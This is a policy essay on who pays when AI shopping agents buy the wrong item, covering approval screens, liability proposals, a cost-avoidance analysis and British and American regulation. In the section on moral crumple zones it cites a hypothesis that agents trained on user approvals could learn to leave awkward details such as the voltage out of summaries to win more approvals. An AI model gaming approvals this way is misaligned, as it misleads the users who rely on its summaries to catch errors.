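The person who gets the blame does not always bear the loss. A British bank may have to refund a customer even if it thinks she was foolish to send money to a fake shop, because ordinary foolishness is not gross negligence. A European shop that described its 110-volt machine correctly did nothing wrong, but it must take the machine back if Maya withdraws from the purchase in time.

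PaymentsJournal's *Searching for Trust in Agentic Commerce* gives the example of an agent that buys light blue shoes instead of dark blue ones, and reports that the burden often falls on the merchant. Even if a card company covered the price, the merchant would still have paid to ship the wrong shoes and might lose the customer.

Conversely, if Maya lives in the euro area and pays a convincing fake shop by bank transfer, most people might sympathise with her, but she will probably lose the €380.

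Blame can still create a loss because, as Elish points out, people who believe they are at fault may not use their legal rights. In Case A, if Maya is too embarrassed to return the machine in time and puts it in a cupboard, her loss rises from €15 to €380. An agent that replies "you approved this order" when she complains could cost her more than any clause in its terms.

### Why critics distrust human approval

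In the best-known critique of human oversight, *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) surveyed 41 policies that require or recommend a human check on government algorithms, for example when a judge receives a computer-generated risk score. Green concludes from the available research that people cannot reliably do the checks these policies expect. The policies can therefore make a faulty system look acceptable and let its vendor and the agency using it shift responsibility to a junior employee.

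Green would require agencies to provide evidence that the proposed oversight works before they adopt an algorithm. For shopping, the equivalent question is whether people using a particular approval screen notice the errors the provider wants to hold them responsible for. In experiments on agents' requests, many people did not notice the errors.

The comparison with government is imperfect. A judge who trusts a bad risk score harms somebody else, while Maya loses her own money, so she has a stronger reason to check. But the judge has training, a salary and colleagues to ask. Maya also wants the machine, which makes her poorly suited to check the purchase. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, recommend that the person overseeing an agent should not benefit from approving its output, but in consumer shopping the overseer almost always does.

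Crootof and colleagues explain that if the law places liability on whoever made the last decision, a system's designer has an incentive to give that decision to a human, even one who has no effective way to change the outcome. Their example is a diagnostic algorithm that leaves the final decision to a doctor. If both are wrong, the doctor is more likely than the developer to be liable, which gives developers a reason not to build software that diagnoses patients by itself.

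Lawyers already recommend approval partly as a defence. Goodwin advises payment providers and merchants to add approval checkpoints for riskier agent purchases. But it also warns that a checkbox alone is not enough and that the record should establish what the consumer reviewed, which gives these companies a reason to build better screens. A company that follows this advice would struggle to blame Maya in Case B, since its own record would show that the voltage was missing from the screen.

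A moral crumple zone can arise without anyone intending it. Mitchell and colleagues describe a possible feedback loop in which developers treat approvals as a sign of success and train their systems to get more of them. Tired users approve confident, easily skimmed summaries, so the systems learn to produce more of those. A shopping agent trained this way might leave out an awkward detail such as the voltage because users approve orders more often when the summary omits it. The loop is a hypothesis, but a developer could test for it by checking whether approvals and returns rise together.

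### The user chose to delegate

Unlike a control-room operator, Maya chose to use the agent, saves time by using it, and could have bought the machine herself. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* that someone who sets an agent to work is morally answerable for what it does, even without being at fault, because they could have taken precautions earlier. On this view, Maya cannot tell the shop that the order had nothing to do with her.

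That is a good reason for Maya to be bound by the sale, but a weaker reason for her to bear the final loss. Someone who hires movers to carry a piano does not thereby agree to pay for the damage if they drop it. If the agent ignored a clear instruction, Maya can be answerable to the shop and still have a fair complaint against the provider.

Maya also knows better than anyone else what she wants. If she asks for blue shoes and dislikes the shade, neither the provider nor the shop could have known she would. The law firm FBT Gibbons' *When the AI Purchase Goes Wrong* treats a purchase as plainly authorised if the agent stayed within clear instructions, even if the user later regrets it. The approval screen is a sensible place to catch unstated preferences, and a user who approves the wrong shade has little ground for complaint. The argument is much weaker for the espresso machine because Maya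 had already told the agent "220 volts".

The harm is also smaller. The accidents at the centre of Elish's paper involved deaths or a nuclear meltdown, and one operator faced prosecution. Maya risks the amount shown on the screen, can often return the goods, and isn't accused of a crime. "Moral crumple zone" can therefore seem too strong a term for a dispute over a coffee machine. But small stakes also make it unreasonable to expect her to inspect every order closely, which weakens the case for calling her careless.

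The strongest reply is that approval is useful because it stops some bad purchases and limits the damage from a faulty or hijacked agent. Such an agent cannot buy 50 machines overnight if the user must approve each one with a face scan. Crootof and colleagues call this a *friction* role, in which a human helps simply by slowing a system down, which a user can do without any technical knowledge of the product.

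They recommend that lawmakers decide which role a human is supposed to play. An approve button can give a user a good way to stop a transaction but a poor way to inspect it. It is fair to hold Maya to the price and the payee if the screen shows both, since she can judge them at a glance. Problems arise when a company treats the same tap as proof that she inspected everything about the goods.

### Would removing the click help?

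With a standing instruction, nobody could say that Maya saw the order and agreed to it, but she would also lose her last chance to stop it. Payments Industry Intelligence's *When AI shops on your behalf, who owns the transaction?* describes a shift in evidence from an action at the moment of purchase to consent given beforehand. Maya could then be blamed for the rules she set instead of for approving the order.

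Suppose an agent makes 100 non-refundable bookings of €380 each and gets two wrong, and its user would catch one of the two on an approval screen. The total loss is €380 with the screen and €760 without it. If she would bear the whole €380 herself, removing the screen leaves her better off only if someone else pays more than half of the €760. That is unlikely in the United States if the bookings stay within her spending limit. It is more plausible in Europe, where the provider could no longer argue that she missed the error on the screen, though she would still have to bring a claim.

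Baum and colleagues argue that people should set an agent's rules in advance and review the results afterwards, because approving every action defeats the purpose of having an agent. Their framework separates several kinds of failure, which could help allocate blame. If Maya forgot to mention the voltage, her instruction was at fault. If the agent turned "220 volts" into the code for a 110-volt model, it mistranslated her instruction, which the provider is in a better position to prevent. But if she has to confirm that code in advance, the problem in Case B simply occurs earlier.

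Experienced users of some agents approve more actions automatically but also interrupt more often, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. Relying on interruption works better for a long research or coding task than for a purchase, which may be complete before anyone can stop it.

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) found that commercial agents often offer only one alternative to repeated prompts, an AI reviewer that users can barely influence. If that reviewer approves a 110-volt machine, the provider's software has both chosen the machine and checked the choice. Blaming Maya would then be harder to justify, even if the terms still required her to pay.

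### Which screens and rules fit the description

The clearest example is a non-refundable hotel room that Maya books through an agent from the United States. She asks for June and the agent chooses July, but the approval screen shows only "Lisbon, three nights, $380", and she approves it. The hotel gave the agent the correct dates, her bank treats the payment as authorised, and the agent provider's terms make her responsible for the purchase. She probably bears most or all of the loss, and each company can cite her approval, even though only the provider had both her request and the dates.

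The description fits much less well if the same screen shows "You asked for June. This booking is for 12–15 July. No refund." If Maya approves the booking, she has made a serious mistake of her own, although the agent made one first.

Legal rules can affect how much of the loss falls on the user as much as the screen's design does. A right to return goods reduces what the user loses from a careless tap, and a court that divides the loss according to fault leaves the provider responsible for part of it. A rule that treats one tap as acceptance of every detail, including those the screen left out, shifts more of the loss to the user, especially if the provider's terms also exclude or cap its liability.

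Case A is harder to classify if Maya has approved hundreds of correct orders on an identical screen. She could have read the voltage, so it is fair to blame her in part. But if the provider knows from its own data that most users miss such a line and leaves the screen unchanged, it has little excuse for blaming her alone.

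## How could the loss be divided instead?

No single rule works well in all four of Maya's cases. Holding the agent provider liable makes the most sense when its software ignored a clear instruction, as in Cases A and B. The argument for sharing the loss among several companies is stronger in Case D, where a fake shop deceived the agent. Case C hardly needs a new rule, because Maya can already recover the extra €50.

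### Five proposals

One option is to make the user bear the loss only if the approval screen clearly showed what was wrong. OpenAI's terms and Wells Fargo's notice to its customers already make users responsible for what their agents buy, and both companies would face more claims otherwise. A disclosure rule would be better for users, since Maya would pay in Case A but not in Case B. Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, has said that fully liable users might have to restrict their agents so tightly that it holds back innovation, according to Pinsent Masons' *‘High’ priority to establish agentic payment protocols, says UK Treasury* (2026).

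A New York enforcement attorney would instead make AI providers bear losses when their software exceeds its instructions, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). The attorney spoke in November at the annual conference of The Clearing House, a payments company owned by large banks. Enforcement attorneys have no money at stake, but the idea also suits banks, which would otherwise receive many of the complaints. The proposal doesn't settle whether Maya's approval in Case A counts as a new instruction. If it does, the agent did what she told it to do, and the provider would not bear the loss under this proposal.

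Under a third proposal, the bank would refund the user and then recover the money from whoever was responsible. PSD2 already requires this when a licensed payment initiation firm causes an unauthorised payment. Extending that rule to purchases of the wrong product would spare Maya from pursuing a software company, but her bank would have to do so instead. The Consumer Bankers Association, which represents retail banks, expects many customers to ask their banks for compensation when an agent purchase goes wrong. It suggests private network rules that would also bind developers, merchants and marketplaces. Banks would benefit if those rules made agent providers share the cost.

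The loss could also be shared in fixed percentages, as in Britain's fraud scheme, where the sending and receiving payment firms each pay half. Freshfields suggests the scheme may indicate how regulators would treat an agent that exceeds its limit. In *What new rules for agentic AI in payments might look like*, Pinsent Masons expects the scheme will need to cover agents manipulated by fraudsters, and raises the possibility of making the developer responsible if its software was vulnerable. Both law firms advise payment companies, which would pay less if agent providers shared the loss.

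Finally, an insurer or card network could guarantee the purchase. American Express has announced such a guarantee, which could lead to more agent purchases on its cards and more developers using its software.

The table shows who would end up paying if Maya could not return the machine. The fixed shares, half for the agent provider and a quarter each for the issuer and the acquirer, are invented.

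| Proposal | A: the screen shows 110 volts | B: the screen omits the voltage | C: the merchant takes €430 instead of €380 | D: the shop is a fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User pays after clear disclosure | Maya | Not Maya; probably the provider | The merchant | Not Maya, but the rule has to say who |
| Provider pays if the agent departs from instructions | The provider, unless her approval replaced her instruction | The provider | The merchant | The provider, if "buy a machine" implies "from a real shop" |
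| Bank refunds first | The issuer, then the provider | The issuer, then the provider | The issuer, then the merchant | The issuer, then the fake shop's acquirer |
| Fixed shares | Provider €190, issuer €95, acquirer €95 | The same | The merchant | The same |
| Insurance or network guarantee | The insurer, if it covers approved orders | The insurer | The merchant | The insurer, if it covers fraud |

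Fixed shares are quick to apply because nobody has to investigate who was at fault. In Case A, though, the two payment firms would pay €190 for an error that neither could see. The same split is easier to defend in Case D because each company had some chance to prevent the loss. The agent examined the shop's website, the issuer monitored the payment, and the acquirer accepted the fraudster as a customer.

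A rule that refunds Maya first determines only who must try to recover the money. It would have to be combined with one of the other rules to determine who finally bears the loss. Without a right to recover from the agent provider, the issuer would in effect insure every agent its customers use.

### Who can prevent the mistake most cheaply?

Wagman suggests asking which party can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. Lawyers and economists call this party the *cheapest cost avoider*, an idea that the legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). Making that party pay for the loss gives it a reason to take the precaution, which lowers the combined cost of mistakes and prevention.

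Suppose an agent gets 2% of purchases wrong and each error costs €60, so the expected loss is €1.20 a purchase. Maya could spend a minute checking each order, which costs her €0.25 if she values her time at €15 an hour. The provider could instead add software that compares her request with the product page for €0.05 a purchase.

| Precaution | Cost per purchase | Share of errors caught | Loss avoided | Net benefit |
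|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maya checks carefully | €0.25 | Half | €0.60 | €0.35 |
| Maya checks, but misses most errors | €0.25 | A tenth | €0.12 | −€0.13 |
| The provider's fix works well | €0.05 | Half | €0.60 | €0.55 |
| The provider's fix works badly | €0.05 | A tenth | €0.12 | €0.07 |

Maya's check is worth making only if it catches more than about 21% of the errors, while the provider's fix has to catch only about 4%. In the experiments on agents' requests, people caught between 14% and 76% of the bad requests, so a real shopper's catch rate could be above or below Maya's 21% threshold.

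If Maya bears the loss, however, the provider has little financial reason to install the fix, because it would spend €0.05 of its own money to save her €0.60. She would pay the €0.05 herself, but users cannot negotiate an app's design with its maker. A rule that makes the provider pay for the errors gives it a reason to install the fix, because it would then save the €0.60 itself.

The two precautions can also be combined. If the fix catches half the errors, the remaining expected loss is €0.60. A check by Maya that catches half of the remaining errors then saves €0.30, slightly more than it costs. If the fix catches 60%, her check saves only €0.24 and is no longer worth a minute of her time. So as agents improve, users can more reasonably approve ordinary purchases without much scrutiny.

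The result changes for expensive mistakes. If the error is a non-refundable €380 hotel booking, the expected loss is €7.60, and even a check that catches a tenth of the errors saves €0.76. Maya should read that screen, and it is fairer to make her bear part of the loss if she doesn't.

The cheapest cost avoider is sometimes someone other than the provider. Only Maya knows which shade of blue she likes. The shop can add a missing voltage to its product page more cheaply than thousands of agents can look it up elsewhere, and the acquirer can investigate a new merchant before the merchant takes its first payment.

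Sometimes the cheapest solution is to make the mistake reversible. Pinsent Masons lists cooling-off periods for purchases by agents among the possible new rules. For flights booked at least a week before departure, US rules already generally require airlines to let customers cancel without charge within 24 hours or to hold a fare for that long. A similar rule for hotels would have let Maya cancel her Lisbon booking, since she noticed the wrong month after ten minutes.

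### The chip-card precedent

Card networks have used liability to encourage prevention before. Until October 2015, American issuers generally bore the loss when a criminal copied a card's magnetic stripe and used the counterfeit in a shop. The main networks then moved this loss to whichever side had not adopted EMV chips, which are much harder to copy. If a criminal copied the stripe of a chip card and used the copy at a shop without a chip terminal, the merchant's side paid. If the shop had a chip terminal, the issuer paid, whether or not the card had a chip.

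Visa later reported that counterfeit fraud at merchants with chip terminals fell by 87% between September 2015 and March 2019. The liability shift was probably one of several reasons, since the chips themselves made cards harder to counterfeit, and some criminals moved to online shopping, where chips don't help. But the shift gave merchants a reason to pay for new terminals whose benefits would otherwise have gone mainly to the banks.

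A network could write a similar rule for agents. The merchant would bear the loss if its product listing omitted the voltage. The agent provider would bear it if the listing included the voltage but the approval screen did not show it next to what the user had asked for. The provider would then pay in both Case A and Case B if the shop's listing included the voltage. If the screen had shown "You asked for 220 volts" beside "This machine: 110 volts", the loss would stay with Maya.

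The comparison has two weaknesses. First, chips were a proven technology by 2015, whereas people using the best approval screen in Hossain and colleagues' experiment still approved about a quarter of the bad requests. A company could install the required screen, stop paying for errors and leave users with most of them. Second, the networks have contracts with issuers and acquirers, but not necessarily with every agent provider. They could fix this by giving payment tokens only to providers that accept the rule.

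### Mandates, liability and loyalty

Wagman, who founded the company Integria AI and may have a commercial interest in the outcome, proposes three changes. The first is a fuller mandate. Besides a spending limit, it would record the user's priorities, the compromises she accepts and when the agent must ask her (for example, "nothing nonrefundable without asking me"). The merchant's agent, the payment provider and anyone who later decides a dispute could check the relevant parts without seeing her private instructions.

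If such a mandate included "220 volts", software could compare it with the shop's listing and stop the order before Maya saw an approval screen. If the order went through anyway, she would have evidence that most records of an individual approval lack. But the agent would still have to write down her request correctly, and few people will spend ten minutes explaining their priorities before buying a coffee machine.

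Wagman also wants a framework that settles liability in advance, for example by applying the lowest-cost test. A clear rule would let insurers price the risk. At present, insurers have to estimate how often agents make mistakes and guess who would have to pay for them.

The proposed duty of loyalty addresses losses that the other proposals miss. Suppose a shop pays the agent provider a commission, and the agent chooses that shop's €380 machine over an identical one for €350. The agent followed Maya's instructions to buy a 220-volt machine for under €400, and the approval screen was accurate, so a rule based on errors would not compensate her for the extra €30. Wagman compares this conflict of interest with that of brokers and financial advisers, whom regulators require to disclose conflicts and act in their clients' best interests. For agents, the duty would need independent checks, because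 an approval screen does not show the cheaper machine.

### Would buyers abuse it?

A rule that makes providers pay will attract some false claims. A buyer who regrets a purchase could say that the agent misunderstood, and may partly believe it. In *2026: The Year of the AI Agent Buying Spree*, a presentation to online merchants, Ben-Ami and Kaur (2026) consider legitimate mistakes, cardholder confusion and buyer's remorse a bigger challenge than traditional fraud. A session at a conference run by Nacha, which governs America's main bank-transfer network, warned that agents could increase friendly fraud, returns and disputes (Nacha's *Agentic Commerce Is Here*).

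False claims also affect prices. Suppose the provider installs the €0.05 fix, which catches half the errors, and pays €60 for each remaining error. This costs it an average of €0.65 a purchase. If it passes on the full amount, a user who makes ten purchases a month pays €6.50 more, which is a lot on top of a €20 subscription. But she is still better off, because without the rule or the fix she would have lost an average of €12 a month to mistakes. If buyers also make false €60 claims on 1% of purchases, the monthly cost rises to €12.50, and honest users are slightly worse off than they would be without the rule or the fix.

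Britain's compulsory refunds for fraud victims did not lead to a surge in claims. Victims made about 126,000 claims between October 2024, when the refunds became compulsory, and June 2025, around 15% fewer than in the same months a year earlier, according to the *Joint response from the Financial Conduct Authority and the Payment Systems Regulator*. This offers some reassurance about refunding users for agents' mistakes. However, many British banks had already been refunding fraud victims voluntarily, and it takes more nerve to invent a crime and agree to a police report than to complain about an agent's purchase.

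Providers could require the buyer to return the goods and check the claim against her original request, much as American Express plans to do. A small excess would discourage trivial claims, but it has to be proportionate to the sums involved. The British scheme's excess of up to £100 would eliminate every claim in the €60 example.

### Careless instructions and small providers

If the provider paid for every disappointing purchase, users would have less reason to say what they want. Making the provider pay only when the agent departs from instructions mostly avoids this, because a user who never mentioned the colour cannot complain about it. Some requirements are so obvious that the agent should assume them. Maya lives in the euro area, so an agent that knows her delivery address should not need to be told that the machine has to work there. For anything less obvious, the agent can ask, which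 takes the user a few seconds and costs the provider almost nothing.

Small providers may be unable to cover large losses. If a faulty update causes 10,000 wrong purchases at €60 each, the loss is €600,000. OpenAI could easily pay that, but a start-up with five employees might close, leaving its users uncompensated and the market more concentrated. Exempting small companies would protect them at their customers' expense, and might tempt large companies to put their agents in small subsidiaries. Compulsory insurance is a better answer, and EU law already requires licensed payment initiation firms to have it or a similar guarantee. But insurers have little claims history for shopping agents, so the first policies could be expensive.

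### Who would prove what the user asked for?

If a rule depends on the user's instructions, someone has to establish what those instructions were. Malcolm Dowden of Pinsent Masons calls this a key problem, because liability can't be allocated until it is clear whether the agent exceeded its authority. Pinsent Masons suggests splitting authorisation into two stages. The first is whether the user allowed the agent to act within certain limits, and the second is whether each transaction stayed within them. The company deploying the agent might take some responsibility for the second stage. For Maya, the outcome would depend on whether the limits included the voltage or only the €400 budget.

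Banks may not know that an agent was involved. Digital Transactions (2026) reports that a major concern for the U.S. Payments Forum, a trade group for banks, networks, merchants and processors, is how to recognise agent transactions and establish who is responsible for them.

The provider holds the chat and designed the screen, so requiring it to produce both would be sensible. If it could not, whoever decided the dispute could accept any plausible account from the user. This would give providers a reason to keep good records, but they would also have to store private conversations for longer.

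### British plans

Britain's Treasury has gone furthest towards reviewing the rules. In July 2026 it gave "high" priority to a trust framework for agent payments, Pinsent Masons reports. The work would cover legal concepts and dispute procedures that clearly assign accountability, ways to identify and verify agents, and common technical standards. The Treasury wants industry to lead on the standards but is open to legislating. Wagman's doubts about industry standards suggest that legislation on liability may be necessary.

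The Treasury's separate consultation on payment law closed on 6 October, according to Linklaters' *UK to future-proof payment services*. The *Payments Forward Plan* (2026) scheduled a response for the last quarter of the year. The response may be late, because the plan scheduled the consultation for the second quarter and the Treasury did not open it until July. HM Treasury's *Modernising payment services regulation* says the government will make any changes to existing regulation through secondary legislation, which is usually quicker than passing a new Act.

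The government has committed to revoking the statutory rules on strong customer authentication (SCA). It found that they reduced fraud but created too much friction for customers, according to A&O Shearman's *UK modernising payment services regulation*. The FCA will set the requirements instead. Pinsent Masons suggests that the FCA could then allow a user to authenticate once and give an agent a limited token for later purchases.

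Moving these rules could also affect who bears a loss. British law currently protects a payer from losses on an unauthorised payment if her bank should have applied strong customer authentication (SCA) but did not. If the government revokes the SCA requirement without replacing that protection, a user whose agent paid without a proper check could be worse off.

In October 2026, the FCA announced plans for a wider framework for "agentic finance", covering agent identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution, according to PYMNTS's *UK's FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026). Rusu (2026), the regulator's chief data, information and intelligence officer, set out the plan in a speech, *Building the future of finance in the age of AI*. Accountability matters most to Maya, but the FCA has not yet proposed who should pay when an agent buys the wrong product.

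Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, has said that relying on a human to approve all of an agent's actions is unlikely to be realistic, Pinsent Masons reports. If the FCA agrees, its framework will probably focus on standing instructions and may do little for people who approve each purchase.

### Requests to Congress

American authorities are not as far along. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reports that federal banking agencies left AI agents out of their guidance in 2026, while state attorneys general urged Congress to do the opposite. The Consumer Bankers Association thinks immediate changes to the law are unlikely and may be unnecessary.

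Another banking group has been more open to government action. In June 2026, Congressman Bill Foster asked what happens legally when an agent makes an unauthorised payment. Paige Pidano Paridon of the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, replied that regulators and Congress should consider that question carefully (Office of Rep. Bill Foster, *AI agents raise new questions around liability and consumer protection*, 2026). Paridon also asked whom an institution is serving when an agent acts for the customer, but did not propose a specific amendment.

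Congress could change the law behind Regulation E, as a bill introduced in 2024 proposed. The Protecting Consumers from Payment Scams Act would have extended refunds to people whom fraudsters trick into sending money, and split the cost between the sending and receiving institutions. It could have helped Maya in Case D if she paid from her bank account, but not in Case A or B, where nobody deceived her.

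The most useful amendment for agents would probably be to the furnished-device exclusion, which can make consumers liable when someone they gave a card to overspends. Congress or the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau could specify that a consumer who gives an agent a recorded limit has not authorised payments beyond it. The user who set a $400 limit would then have a clear refund claim if her agent spent $900, whether it used a token or her card number. The amendment would not help her if she had approved the $900 order herself.
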